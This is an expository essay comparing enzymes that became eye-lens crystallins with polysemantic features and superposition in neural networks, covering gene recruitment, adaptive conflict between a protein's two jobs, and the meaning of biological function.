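# Lens crystallins, moonlighting proteins and shared features in neural networks

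## Genes, proteins, neurons and features: the terms needed

A crystallin is any protein abundant enough in the lens of an eye to contribute to its transparency and its ability to bend light. Crystallins are defined by this role and are not a family of related molecules. *Molecular Biology and Evolution of Crystallins* (Wistow, 1995) describes how lenses have always depended on existing proteins that took on this new structural role. Some of these proteins are enzymes that still do ordinary chemical work in other tissues. Parts of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also have several uses. A single unit of a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, and a single internal representation can feed several separate computations. The two fields have little vocabulary in common apart from the word "function", whose meaning biologists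 and philosophers have debated for decades.

### Genes and proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that depends mostly on the order of the amino acids, and this shape determines what the protein can bind to, how well it dissolves and how much heat it can withstand. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. The reaction usually happens in one small pocket, the active site, which leaves most of the molecule free for other contacts.

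A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies the order of amino acids in a protein. In gene expression, a cell copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, and builds the protein from the copy. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a lens cell mainly in which genes it expresses and how strongly. Much of the control over expression lies in the promoter, a stretch of DNA near the start of the gene where the copying machinery attaches. Other proteins raise or lower the rate of copying by attaching to the promoter and to control regions farther away.

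DNA therefore determines both a protein's make-up and where and in what quantity it is made, and these can change separately. A change in a promoter can bring a protein into a new tissue, or increase its amount there, without changing any of its amino acids. Enzymes could become lens crystallins because such changes are possible.

Mutations are changes in DNA that arise from copying errors and damage, regardless of what the organism needs. In natural selection, carriers of one variant leave more surviving offspring than carriers of another, so the first variant becomes more common over the generations. Selection also keeps proteins from changing, which matters just as much for proteins with two jobs. Most changes to a working protein are harmful and their carriers leave fewer descendants, so the protein stays much the same for very long periods. A variant that makes little difference to survival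 can also spread by chance.

A copying error sometimes leaves the genome with two copies of a gene, which is called gene duplication. One copy can then keep the original function while the other accumulates mutations and gains a new one. If a single gene's protein has two functions, there is no spare copy, so any mutation that alters the protein alters it for both.

Co-option occurs when an existing structure acquires a new use. Feathers are a common example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), feathers may first have spread because of a role in mating displays, later have helped with keeping warm, and later still have become widespread because they make good control surfaces for flight. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for such transitions, partly because the older word,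 "pre-adaptation", sounded as if evolution had prepared the trait in advance. Their term also covers traits that selection had not shaped for any use before the new one.

### Neurons, activations and features

An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and outputs the result. Many networks replace a negative result with zero, so the neuron outputs a positive number only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The output is called the neuron's activation. In such a network, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 2 give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so its activation is 3. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so its activation is 0.

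Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input. A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations. This list changes with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Large language models have thousands of neurons in a layer, and their inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. In a layer with two neurons, for example, every state of the layer is a point on a plane, with the activation of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and that of neuron 2 on the vertical axis. Suppose that an arrow from the origin to (0.6, 0.8) represents furriness. A perpendicular from the point to the arrow's line then shows how furry the network represents the input to be,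 measured by how far along the line it lands. For the point (3, 4), this is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A neuron in the next layer with weights 0.6 and 0.8 would compute the same number. Any later part of the network that takes a feature as input in this way is a reader of that feature, and one direction can have many readers.

A second arrow, at right angles to the first, points 0.8 to the right and 0.6 down and stands for "metallic". The point (3, 4) has a metallic value of 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so the layer represents something very furry and not at all metallic. Neither arrow runs along an axis, so both neurons take part in both features. Neuron 1's activation rises for both fur and metal, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to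 images of both cats and cars.

The sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a third arrow, for "wet", points straight to the right. The furry point (3, 4) then scores 3 on wetness, although nothing in the input was wet. This error is called interference. Networks tolerate a good deal of it, which lets them hold more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

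The drawing illustrates a hypothesis, though one with much evidence for it, and researchers have not settled what a feature is. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and add that these units need not match any human concept. The length along an arrow can also mean more than one thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that for a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the length tends to follow the degree. For a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it is closer to a measure of how prominent the text makes the bridge.

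### Loss, pretraining and fine-tuning

A network's features come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

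Gradient descent is the procedure that does the adjusting. For each weight *w* it calculates how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over enormous numbers of examples.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Beckmann and Queloz stress that features arise only as far as they help with this. For example, the model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions.

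Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on new data or a new objective. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model is trained to predict their judgements, and its scores become the reward for training the first. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it can use the many features the model already has.

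Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that both make some configurations persist because of their effects. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says that one can picture gradient descent as a selective force on randomly initialised weights, but that the process is strongly directed because a cost function steers it throughout. Gradient descent calculates which change to make, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they would help.

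### What a part does and what it is for

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but no one thinks animals have hearts in order to make the noise. *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) uses this example to separate two meanings of "function". In the causal-role sense, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, regardless of the part's history. In the selected-effect sense, its function is the effect that explains why the part is there, because selection favoured organisms in which the part had that effect. *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’* quotes the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who used the selected-effect sense when he said that the heart evolved "*because* it pumped blood".

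In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, claimed a "biochemical function" for more than 80% of it. Doolittle and colleagues object that ENCODE counted almost any activity as a function, which is a very loose causal-role sense of the word, and that the figure could not show that selection maintains those stretches of DNA. They also note that most biologists would accept that a gene "functions in" the progress of a disease, but not that the gene's function is to cause the disease.

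Causal roles are much easier to establish than selected effects, because a researcher can remove a part and see what fails, whereas selection history leaves only indirect evidence. The selected-effect sense is still the right one for asking about shared jobs, because it separates a job from a lucky side effect. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives two more reasons to prefer it. It explains why a trait exists, and it allows for malfunction, since a broken arm keeps a function that it currently cannot perform. The selected-effect sense also allows one trait to have several functions, if selection has favoured the trait for several effects.

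Co-option makes the definition harder to apply. *Do ecosystems have functions?* sets out the strict view that a new effect, however useful, is not a function until selection has stabilised it over several generations. Critics reply that nobody can say when this happens or when an old function lapses. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith answered by counting only recent selection, but many critics remain unconvinced, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even so, his version is more useful for proteins with two jobs, because the question becomes whether selection now removes variants that do either job badly.

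The function of a feature in a neural network can similarly be defined as the rewarded effect on the output that led training to keep it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same idea to weights, whose function is their role in reducing the loss. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use training history to support a broader claim, that the internal states of some language models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, can be about things in the world.

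The biological notion of function may not extend to neural networks, since weights do not reproduce. Garson's version of the theory does not require reproduction, only that a trait persisted better than its rivals because of what it did. His main example is the connections between nerve cells that survive while others wither. But his theory is about biological function and leaves artifacts aside, and a network under gradient descent has no obvious population of rivals. The form of the explanation does carry over, in that something is there because of an effect it had.

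In neural networks, as in hearts, what a part does can differ from what it is for. A feature's function depends on what training kept it for, while its effects under an intervention may be something else. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced its activation to ten times its normal maximum, a technique called steering, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the direction has a causal role in what the model writes. It does not show that training ever rewarded the model for identifying itself as a bridge, which is very unlikely.

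A use can also become a function. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it and the makers then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it became a toy. WD-40 was made to drive water off machine parts. People use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the makers ever reformulated it for that, and Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still only a water displacer. They liken fine-tuned language models to Play-Doh, because developers optimise them for answering questions after training them to predict the next token.

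Their test requires redesign, so it is slightly stricter than the selected-effect sense of function. A protein can gain a function without changing, provided that selection now removes changes that would spoil the new use. Likewise, a feature can keep its direction through fine-tuning while new downstream parts of the network come to depend on it. If removing the feature would raise the fine-tuning loss, training is also preserving it for the new use.

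### The question

A goal is an internal representation that a system uses to rank outcomes whenever it chooses an action, across many different situations. A feature in a neural network might come to serve as a goal while keeping an earlier job. Pretraining leaves a language model with many features that help it predict text, and Beckmann and Queloz list features for emotional expressions, for requests to develop a weapon and for refusing to answer. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for how it behaves, which might make its choices depend on one of these features. The model would then favour outcomes that score high on that feature, and the feature would still help it predict text. Lens proteins can show how a second job arises and what keeps it in place alongside the first, but they don't rank outcomes, so the evidence about goals has to come from networks.

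## How a working enzyme became a lens protein

### What a lens needs from its proteins

A lens bends light because light travels more slowly through it than through the fluid around it. The refractive index, *n*, measures the slowing. It is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by the speed in the material, and for water it is about 1.33. Lens cells raise their index above that of water by holding large amounts of dissolved protein, and the index climbs almost in a straight line with the concentration:

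*n* = *n*₀ + (d*n*/d*c*) × *c*

Here *n*₀ is the index of the fluid without any protein, *c* is the number of grams of protein in each millilitre, and d*n*/d*c* is the amount by which the index rises for each extra gram per millilitre. Biochemists commonly take *n*₀ as 1.335 for a dilute salt solution like the one inside a cell, and d*n*/d*c* as about 0.185 mL/g for protein. A lens with 0.35 g of protein per millilitre then has

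*n* = 1.335 + 0.185 × 0.35 ≈ 1.40

Both constants are general values and not measurements on a particular lens, so the answer is an estimate.

The kind of protein has little effect on the refractive index. The value of d*n*/d*c* depends on which amino acids a protein contains, but a chain several hundred amino acids long includes most of the twenty kinds. Their differences largely average out, so most soluble proteins have values within a few per cent of one another. Replacing every protein in the lens above with one whose value is 5% higher would raise the index from 1.400 to 1.403. The gamma-crystallins, one of the three families found in vertebrate lenses generally, are a partial exception. Posner (2026), in *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens*, notes that they are unusually rich in the amino acid cysteine, which probably adds to their refractive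 power.

Protein concentration matters far more, and it varies widely. According to Wistow's 1995 book, protein makes up as much as 70% of the lens's wet weight in some aquatic animals and as little as 20% in birds. A gram of protein takes up roughly 0.73 mL, so these figures correspond to about 0.86 and 0.21 g/mL, for which the formula gives refractive indices of about 1.49 and 1.37. The formula is linear and only roughly accurate at the higher concentration. Protein can be twice as concentrated in the centre of a lens as in its outer layers, which makes the lens more powerful than its curvature alone would.

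Concentrating protein in a lens is easier than keeping it clear. Egg white turns opaque when cooked because its proteins unfold and form clumps that scatter light. For particles much smaller than the wavelength of light, the scattered intensity grows with the square of the particle's mass, so a clump of a hundred molecules scatters about a hundred times as much light as the same molecules do when they are well apart. Crystallins must avoid clumping for as long as the animal lives, because the long, thin fibre cells that make up most of the lens do not replace them.

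Changing a single amino acid on a crystallin's surface can cloud the lens, and Wistow (2012), in *The human crystallin gene families*, lists inherited cataracts with this cause. Heat can also cloud the lens. Posner describes an experiment on lenses from twelve vertebrate species, from an Antarctic fish living at −2 °C to a desert lizard that reaches 47 °C, in which the lenses of warmer-bodied species stayed clear at higher temperatures. So although almost any soluble protein can supply the refraction, far fewer can do it for years at high concentration without clumping.

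### An enzyme in the duck's lens

Epsilon-crystallin is a major component of the lens in many birds and in all the crocodilians examined so far. The protein was already familiar, but no one knew what it was until 1987, when Graeme Wistow, later of the US National Eye Institute, and two colleagues sequenced part of the duck version and found that it closely matched lactate dehydrogenase B. This enzyme, which is plentiful in heart muscle, converts lactate to pyruvate and back. To do so, it binds a cofactor (a small helper molecule) that carries hydrogen. This cofactor is called NADH when it is carrying hydrogen and NAD⁺ when it is not.

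A close match could have meant only that the two proteins shared an ancestor, as many proteins with different jobs do. So the researchers compared fragments of epsilon-crystallin with fragments of lactate dehydrogenase B purified from duck heart. Wistow recounts that the sequences differed at only two positions, where an asparagine in the lens protein had changed chemically with age. The lens protein is much older than the heart protein because the lens never replaces it. The lens protein also catalysed the same reaction as the enzyme.

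Hendriks, Mulders and colleagues (1988), in *Duck lens epsilon-crystallin and lactate dehydrogenase B4 are identical*, tested the remaining possibility, that the duck had two nearly identical genes, one for the heart and one for the lens. They isolated and sequenced DNA copies of the RNA from which the lens makes epsilon-crystallin. Using these copies, they showed that the duck has a single gene for lactate dehydrogenase B, so the same gene encodes the enzyme in the heart and the crystallin in the lens.

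Epsilon-crystallin, which is the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, accounts for 10–25% of the soluble protein in the lenses of many seabirds, waterfowl and other birds that hunt in bright light, and for more than 40% in Anna's hummingbird. If a hummingbird's lens is 20% protein, like the softest bird lenses, the enzyme makes up about 8% of the lens's weight. That is more than the lens could plausibly need for the reaction the enzyme catalyzes.

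Delta-crystallin, the main lens protein of most birds and reptiles, was even better known as a lens protein, and researchers took longer to recognise it as an enzyme. Ma, Chauss and colleagues (2022), in *Patterns of Crystallin Gene Expression in Differentiation State Specific Regions*, put it at 60–70% of the soluble protein in the embryonic chicken lens, and Wistow's book gives more than 80%. When researchers published the first chicken sequences, they noticed no resemblance to any other protein. The sequence of yeast argininosuccinate lyase came out at the same time, but sequence databases were still at an early stage and nobody compared the two. Researchers found the match only after the sequence of the human enzyme had entered a database. The enzyme splits a larger molecule to release the amino acid arginine, a step that the mammalian liver uses to make urea.

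Piatigorsky, O'Brien and colleagues (1988), in *Gene sharing by delta-crystallin and argininosuccinate lyase*, measured whether the lens protein could carry out the enzyme's reaction. Duck delta-crystallin had extremely high activity, while chicken delta-crystallin had much lower but still significant activity. According to Wistow's book, crude extract of duck lens, which also contains all the other soluble lens proteins, had a quarter of the activity of the purified human enzyme. Extract of embryonic chicken lens was more active than extracts of other chicken tissues but much less active than the pure enzyme. The species differ because birds have two copies of the gene, and the chicken lens relies on the one whose protein has lost its activity.

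Gene structure provided separate evidence that the enzyme and the lens protein share an origin. In most animal genes, the coding parts are separated by introns, stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. *Structure of the rat argininosuccinate lyase gene* (1989) found that the rat has one such gene, in 16 coding pieces, and that its introns fall at the same places in the protein-coding sequence as those of the chicken delta-crystallin genes. Two genes with separate origins would be very unlikely to match at every intron. The comparison also indicates that the enzyme role came first, because the enzyme is ancient and widespread, while its use in the lens is limited to one branch of the vertebrates and the rat lens contains no delta-crystallin.

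Researchers sometimes discovered a lens protein before they knew that it was an enzyme. One example is zeta-crystallin, which makes up 7–10% of the soluble protein in a guinea pig's lens. Its sequence placed it among the alcohol dehydrogenases, but it bound a different cofactor, NADPH. After testing several possible substrates, researchers found that it was a previously unknown enzyme that transfers hydrogen from NADPH to quinones, a class of ring-shaped compounds.

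### More of the same protein, in one tissue

Wistow uses the term "gene recruitment" for the step in which an enzyme's gene acquires an additional job. In the lens, this step is a large rise in the gene's expression. The protein need not change at all, and at first it keeps its old role in other tissues.

Lens cells switch on their characteristic genes with a small set of transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and control gene expression. These include Maf, Sox2 and the best known, Pax6, which helps build eyes in animals as different as flies and mice. Wistow explained in a 2012 review that much the same factors drive the high expression of crystallins from unrelated families. A gene that acquires binding sites for these factors can come under the control of those already present in the lens.

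In many crystallin genes, the new sites for lens expression sit beside the sites for expression elsewhere, in the same promoter. The guinea pig gene for zeta-crystallin instead has two promoters, one that drives expression in other tissues and one that drives it in the lens and depends on sites for Pax6 and Maf. Changes to the lens promoter can therefore alter the amount of protein in the lens with little effect on the rest of the body. Camels and llamas also use zeta-crystallin in their lenses, and gene sequences from the guinea pig and the llama show that the two lineages recruited it independently, though in very similar ways.

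Ma and colleagues followed the rise in crystallin expression within the lens. They dissected lenses from 13-day chick embryos into four zones, from the thin layer of dividing cells at the front to the mature fibre cells at the centre, and sequenced the RNA from two pooled sets of a hundred lenses. The general vertebrate crystallins and the chicken's main delta-crystallin together accounted for 47% of the RNA transcripts in the front layer and 89% in the fibre cells. Expression of the delta-crystallin gene rose most sharply where cells turn into fibres. Every gene in the three groups of co-expressed crystallins had a predicted binding site for Maf nearby. These sites were predicted by matching DNA sequences, which does not show that Maf binds there or causes the rise in expression.

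Alpha-enolase, an enzyme in the pathway that breaks down sugar, may have needed much less change to become a lens protein. It is also tau-crystallin in the lenses of turtles and some other animals. In the duck, *Structure and expression of the duck alpha-enolase/tau-crystallin-encoding gene* (1991) found more of its RNA in the lens than in the liver by the fourteenth day of embryonic development, and more in the front layer of the lens than in the fibres. But Wistow reports that the gene's promoter was strongly active in every kind of cultured cell, not especially in lens cells. The enzyme is plentiful in many populations of dividing stem cells, including the front layer of the lens. In a small lens such as the lamprey's, where this layer forms a large part of the whole, a lot of enolase is therefore present without any special lens control. The change has clearly gone further in the turtle,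 where enolase makes up 46% of the protein in the front layer of the lens and is also abundant in the fibres, at 6.5% in the centre.

### The recruited enzymes

The figures below come from Wistow's book, except the chicken figure, which is from Ma and colleagues, and the human entry, which is from Wistow's 2012 review. Most are shares of soluble protein, but some are shares of all lens protein.

| Animal | Enzyme and its name in the lens | Share of lens protein | Enzyme activity in the lens protein |
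|---|---|---|---|
| Seabirds and waterfowl; Anna's hummingbird | Lactate dehydrogenase B (epsilon) | 10–25%; over 40% in the hummingbird | Active, as measured in the duck |
| Chicken embryo; duck | Argininosuccinate lyase (delta) | 60–70% in the chicken embryo | Very low in the chicken, high in the duck |
| Turtle; sea lamprey | Alpha-enolase (tau) | About 10%; 13% | Active in the turtle, at a low level |
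| Guinea pig | Quinone oxidoreductase (zeta) | 7–10% | Active |
| Elephant shrews | Aldehyde dehydrogenase 1 (eta) | About 25% in one genus, 10% in another | Active on retinal, a form of vitamin A |
| Human fetus | Betaine-homocysteine methyltransferase, BHMT (psi) | No protein figure; the most abundant transcript | Not stated |
| Squid | Glutathione S-transferase (S) | Most of the lens protein | Absent in most of the copies |

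The human entry needs some caution because abundant RNA does not always mean abundant protein. A collection of RNA copies from the fetal human lens contained more copies from the BHMT gene than from any other, and Wistow concludes that the gene should count as a human crystallin gene. But the same review describes a human beta-crystallin gene whose RNA is abundant in the adult lens but whose protein is scarce, probably because lens cells translate the RNA inefficiently.

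There is also no fixed amount at which an enzyme becomes a crystallin. Enolase is quite abundant in the human lens, yet Wistow leaves it off the human list and calls the test "rather subjective". This may explain a disagreement about fish. Posner writes that nobody has found tau-crystallin in fishes, while the survey in Wistow's book detected it in the gar, a freshwater fish, and in the lamprey.

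The elephant shrew's lens protein, aldehyde dehydrogenase 1, shows why a crystallin might remain an active enzyme even when the lens has no use for so much activity. It turns retinal into retinoic acid, a signal that guides the development of the eye. Enzymes of this kind work as clusters of four chains. Wistow suggests that if the lens made large amounts of an inactive version, it would form mixed clusters with the few active chains and almost eliminate the enzyme's activity, which could harm the developing lens.

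### Why enzymes

Nearly all the proteins recruited for the lenses of land vertebrates are ordinary metabolic enzymes. Wistow's explanation, in *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"*, a chapter of the 1995 book, starts with the properties a lens protein needs. It must be stable enough to last for years and stay dissolved in a crowded cell without sticking to other lens components. Large amounts of it must not change what the cell does, which rules out most proteins that carry signals, control genes or assemble into the cell's internal scaffolding. It also helps if the gene is already active in the lens or easy to switch on there.

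Many enzymes meet these conditions. They are compact and soluble, and hundreds of millions of years of selection have kept them stable. Even a huge excess of a working enzyme usually need not disturb the cell's chemistry, because an enzyme speeds up a reaction in both directions without changing its equilibrium. If another, slower step limits a pathway, adding more of the enzyme will not make the pathway run faster. Wistow observes that the recruited enzymes generally catalyze steps that do not limit their pathways. He also raises the possibility that lens cells keep their working metabolism in a compartment separate from the mass of crystallins.

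In 1993, Kim and Wistow directly tested whether a lens can tolerate excess enzyme by inserting the whole duck gene for alpha-enolase into mice. Enolase rose in all the animals' tissues. In the lens it rose about sevenfold, close to the level of some individual beta-crystallins, and the mice showed no evident ill effects. The experiment makes it plausible that a single genetic change could give a lens a large dose of a new protein without harm. However, it tested only one enzyme, which the lens already contains in quantity, and the mice had far less of it than a hummingbird has lactate dehydrogenase. A slight loss of lens clarity that would shorten the lives of wild animals would also be hard to see in laboratory mice.

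The criteria also have weaknesses. Wistow drew them up after seeing which proteins lenses had recruited, so they gain little support from the fact that those proteins meet them. Mu-crystallin, which makes up as much as a quarter of the soluble lens protein in some Australian marsupials, fits them awkwardly. It was easy to isolate but very hard to keep dissolved, which Wistow calls an unexpected problem for a crystallin. Other proteins may keep it dissolved inside the lens. Alpha-crystallins, which belong to a family that protects cells from heat damage, can stop other proteins from clumping.

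### Softer lenses, protection or convenience

Fish see well with the older crystallin families, and Wistow's main explanation for why lenses took on new proteins is the move to land about 350 million years ago. In air the cornea, the curved front of the eye, does most of the focusing because light slows sharply as it passes from air into tissue. Under water light barely slows at the cornea, so a fish needs a hard, dense, spherical lens to focus. On land a softer lens is more useful because an animal can change its shape to focus at different distances. Gamma-crystallins pack the most densely, and adding another protein with more water around it would dilute them and soften the lens.

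Birds fit this account well. The chicken lens has replaced its embryonic gamma-crystallins with delta-crystallin, and bird lenses are among the softest known. In the one rufous elephant shrew examined, the recruited enzyme had largely displaced the gamma-crystallins, while a related species with less of the enzyme still had them. Wistow warns, however, that the first animal may simply have been old. Human lenses have at most a third as much gamma-crystallin as rodent lenses, and BHMT may help make up for the loss.

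But softness cannot be the whole explanation. Epsilon-crystallin appeared in the ancestors of birds and crocodiles, whose lenses already contained delta-crystallin and had presumably already softened. Enzymes can evidently serve in a hard lens too, since the squid's lens is as hard and dry as a fish's, with up to 70% protein, and consists mostly of proteins descended from an enzyme.

For epsilon-crystallin, Wistow instead proposes protection from ultraviolet light. NADH absorbs ultraviolet strongly at about 340 nanometres, and NAD⁺ does not. Birds can see in the near ultraviolet because some light-sensitive cells in their retinas respond best at 370 nanometres, and they are exposed to ultraviolet glare from the sky and the surface of water. A lens full of lactate dehydrogenase could hold enough NADH to filter out some of that light. The enzyme would then be useful because it binds its cofactor,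 whether or not it catalyses the reaction.

The evidence for this comes from which animals have the protein. Herons, gannets, gulls, swifts and hummingbirds have epsilon-crystallin, and all of them feed in bright light or look down through water. Sparrows, chickens and owls, which feed on the ground or in dim light, lack it, and so do penguins, which hunt entirely under water. Geckos show a similar pattern. Two genera that are active by day have each recruited an extra lens protein, while researchers found no extra protein in nocturnal species. One of the two proteins is another enzyme that binds NAD, and both were added to lenses that already contained delta-crystallin.

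These patterns are suggestive, but related animals share both habits and proteins through common descent, so fifty species provide fewer than fifty independent tests. The geckos are better evidence than the birds because the two gecko genera acquired different proteins. Wistow also speculated that the pecten, a folded structure full of blood vessels in the bird's eye, might help to supply the lens with NADH, but he acknowledged that there was no direct evidence and that the experiments would be difficult. NADH cannot explain every case, since enolase and argininosuccinate lyase do not use it and the elephant shrew's enzyme prefers NAD⁺, which does not absorb at 340 nanometres.

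The simplest explanation is that lenses evolved using whatever suitable protein was available. Piatigorsky and Wistow noted in *Enzyme/crystallins* (1989) that the lens seems to tolerate very different proteins, and the same enzymes turn up repeatedly in unrelated animals. Quinone oxidoreductase became a lens protein separately in guinea pigs and camels. Relatives of aldehyde dehydrogenase serve as lens proteins in elephant shrews and octopuses, and in the light organ that some squid use for signalling or camouflage. Several of these proteins were already present in the eye. Mu-crystallin occurs in the retina's light-sensitive cells, where Pax6 may also be active, so its gene may have needed only minor promoter changes to be highly expressed in the lens.

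Swifts provide the clearest evidence that the choice of protein is partly arbitrary. Almost all other birds have plenty of delta-crystallin, but the chimney swift has no detectable amount, and lactate dehydrogenase seems to replace it adequately. The barn swallow, which catches insects in much the same way, has the usual large amount. Selection in these birds evidently maintains a clear lens with enough protein in it, and more than one enzyme can meet that need. Availability does not explain why a new lens protein spread through a population. To spread, it would have had to confer some advantage or at least do no harm. For delta-crystallin, the advantage was probably a softer lens. For epsilon-crystallin, the leading proposal is protection from ultraviolet light, which still rests on comparisons between species.

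## What happens when one gene is selected for two jobs

A mutation in the duck's gene for lactate dehydrogenase B alters the protein in the heart and in the lens at once, so selection acts on the mutation through both organs. Suppose that the mutation changes a bird's expected number of surviving offspring by a small fraction *s*(heart) through the enzyme's work and by *s*(lens) through the clarity of the lens. The total effect is then roughly

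*s* = *s*(heart) + *s*(lens)

If a new amino acid raises a duck's fitness by 0.3% because the lens scatters less light, and lowers it by 0.1% because the enzyme works slightly worse, the net gain is 0.2%. The variant will tend to spread, and ducks will end up with a worse enzyme in their hearts. These invented numbers illustrate how selection for a second job can make a protein worse at its first.

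A gene with two jobs is in adaptive conflict when changes that improve its protein for one job make it worse at the other. Similarly, two parts of a neural network that use the same feature can need it to change in different ways. Many mutations cause no such conflict. One that makes the protein unfold easily, for example, is bad for both jobs, and selection removes it. Wistow argues in *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"* that one gene can do both jobs indefinitely as long as neither interferes with the other. If they do conflict, an accidental duplication of the gene lets selection separate them.

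### One gene for both jobs

The duck's heart and lens contain the same lactate dehydrogenase, so Wistow and his colleagues concluded in *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987) that the lens had taken on the enzyme unchanged. But Hendriks (1989), in *Molecular Evolution of Eye Lens Proteins*, identified nine positions, out of more than 330, at which the duck enzyme differs from the human, pig and chicken enzymes alike. None of the nine is in the active site. The most striking are positions 115 and 119, which lie on the protruding corners of the four-chain enzyme. At both, the duck has glycine, the smallest amino acid, in place of the bulkier asparagine and phenylalanine. Hendriks suggested that rounding off the corners lets the molecules pack closely in the lens.

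*The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins*, another chapter of Wistow's 1995 book, gives a related explanation. Phenylalanine is an oily amino acid, and an exposed patch of it could make proteins stick together. Vertebrates in general have kept the asparagine and the phenylalanine, but most species that use the enzyme as a crystallin have the glycines instead. Wistow infers that the glycines don't help the enzyme work and spread because of the lens.

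Biochemists have measured what the glycines cost by putting the old amino acids back into the duck protein. The speed of many enzymes follows the Michaelis–Menten equation,

*v* = *k*cat × *S* / (*K*m + *S*)

where *v* is the number of molecules that each active site converts per second, *S* is the concentration of the starting material, and *k*cat is the top speed. *K*m is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half that speed, so an enzyme with a low *K*m works well even when its starting material is scarce. The duck protein with both old amino acids restored had a lower *K*m for pyruvate than the natural one, and its overall shape was not noticeably different. The glycines therefore make the enzyme somewhat less effective at low concentrations of pyruvate. In the lens the huge amount of enzyme more than makes up for this. The duck's heart has the same glycines without the same surplus,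 although ducks evidently manage with them.

The duck enzyme's four-chain cluster also splits into two pairs more readily than those of other vertebrate lactate dehydrogenases, with a dissociation constant of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, and the pairs are relatively unstable. This should matter little in a lens. If the enzyme makes up a tenth of the protein in a lens that is 20% protein, its concentration is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ moles per litre, and only about 2% of it would be in pairs.

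These experiments show that the glycines make the enzyme worse. Their benefit to the lens is inferred from their positions and from which animals have them, and two birds complicate that inference. The chimney swift and Anna's hummingbird have large amounts of the enzyme in their lenses but have kept the asparagine and phenylalanine. Both birds use energy very fast, and Wistow suggests that even a slightly worse enzyme would harm them. They also have little or no delta-crystallin, so he proposes that the unmodified enzyme interacts badly with delta-crystallin, and that these birds reduced their delta-crystallin instead of changing the enzyme. In chickens, on his account, the enzyme lost its lens job and its sequence went back to the older form. The explanation fits the facts, but the harmful interaction is a conjecture. Swifts and hummingbirds also belong to the same order, so they may have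 inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case they would count as a single case.

A second job could also change how fast a protein evolves. Amino acid changes build up in a protein at a roughly steady rate, known as a molecular clock. New demands could raise that rate by favouring changes, or lower it by ruling out changes that used to be harmless. Wistow notes that the biochemist Allan Wilson and two colleagues had proposed that recruitment to the lens explained why lactate dehydrogenase B evolved at different rates in different orders of birds. That is plausible, but nine unusual positions in one duck are weak evidence for it, since measuring a rate requires dates and a comparison with many birds that never used the enzyme as a lens protein. Hendriks's family tree of the lactate dehydrogenases has a much clearer acceleration in the form found in mammalian testes, which has changed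 about four times as fast as the A form since rodents and primates diverged. That form comes from a duplicated gene, not a shared one.

Despite its costs, this kind of sharing can last a very long time. The common ancestor of birds and crocodiles lived more than 200 million years ago and probably already had lactate dehydrogenase in its lens, and the duck still uses one gene for both jobs. *Tau-crystallin/alpha-enolase* (1988) reported that the duck also has a single gene for enolase and tau-crystallin. Wistow suspects that conflict between the two jobs is usually mild in the lens, which would explain why so many enzyme crystallins are still encoded by single genes.

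### Two copies that specialise

Birds have two copies of the gene for argininosuccinate lyase, which is also their delta-crystallin. In chickens and ducks the copies, delta-1 and delta-2, lie next to each other on the chromosome, about 4,000 to 4,500 bases apart. In the duck the two proteins are 94% identical. When researchers made them separately in cultured cells, delta-2 was an active enzyme and delta-1 had no detectable activity.

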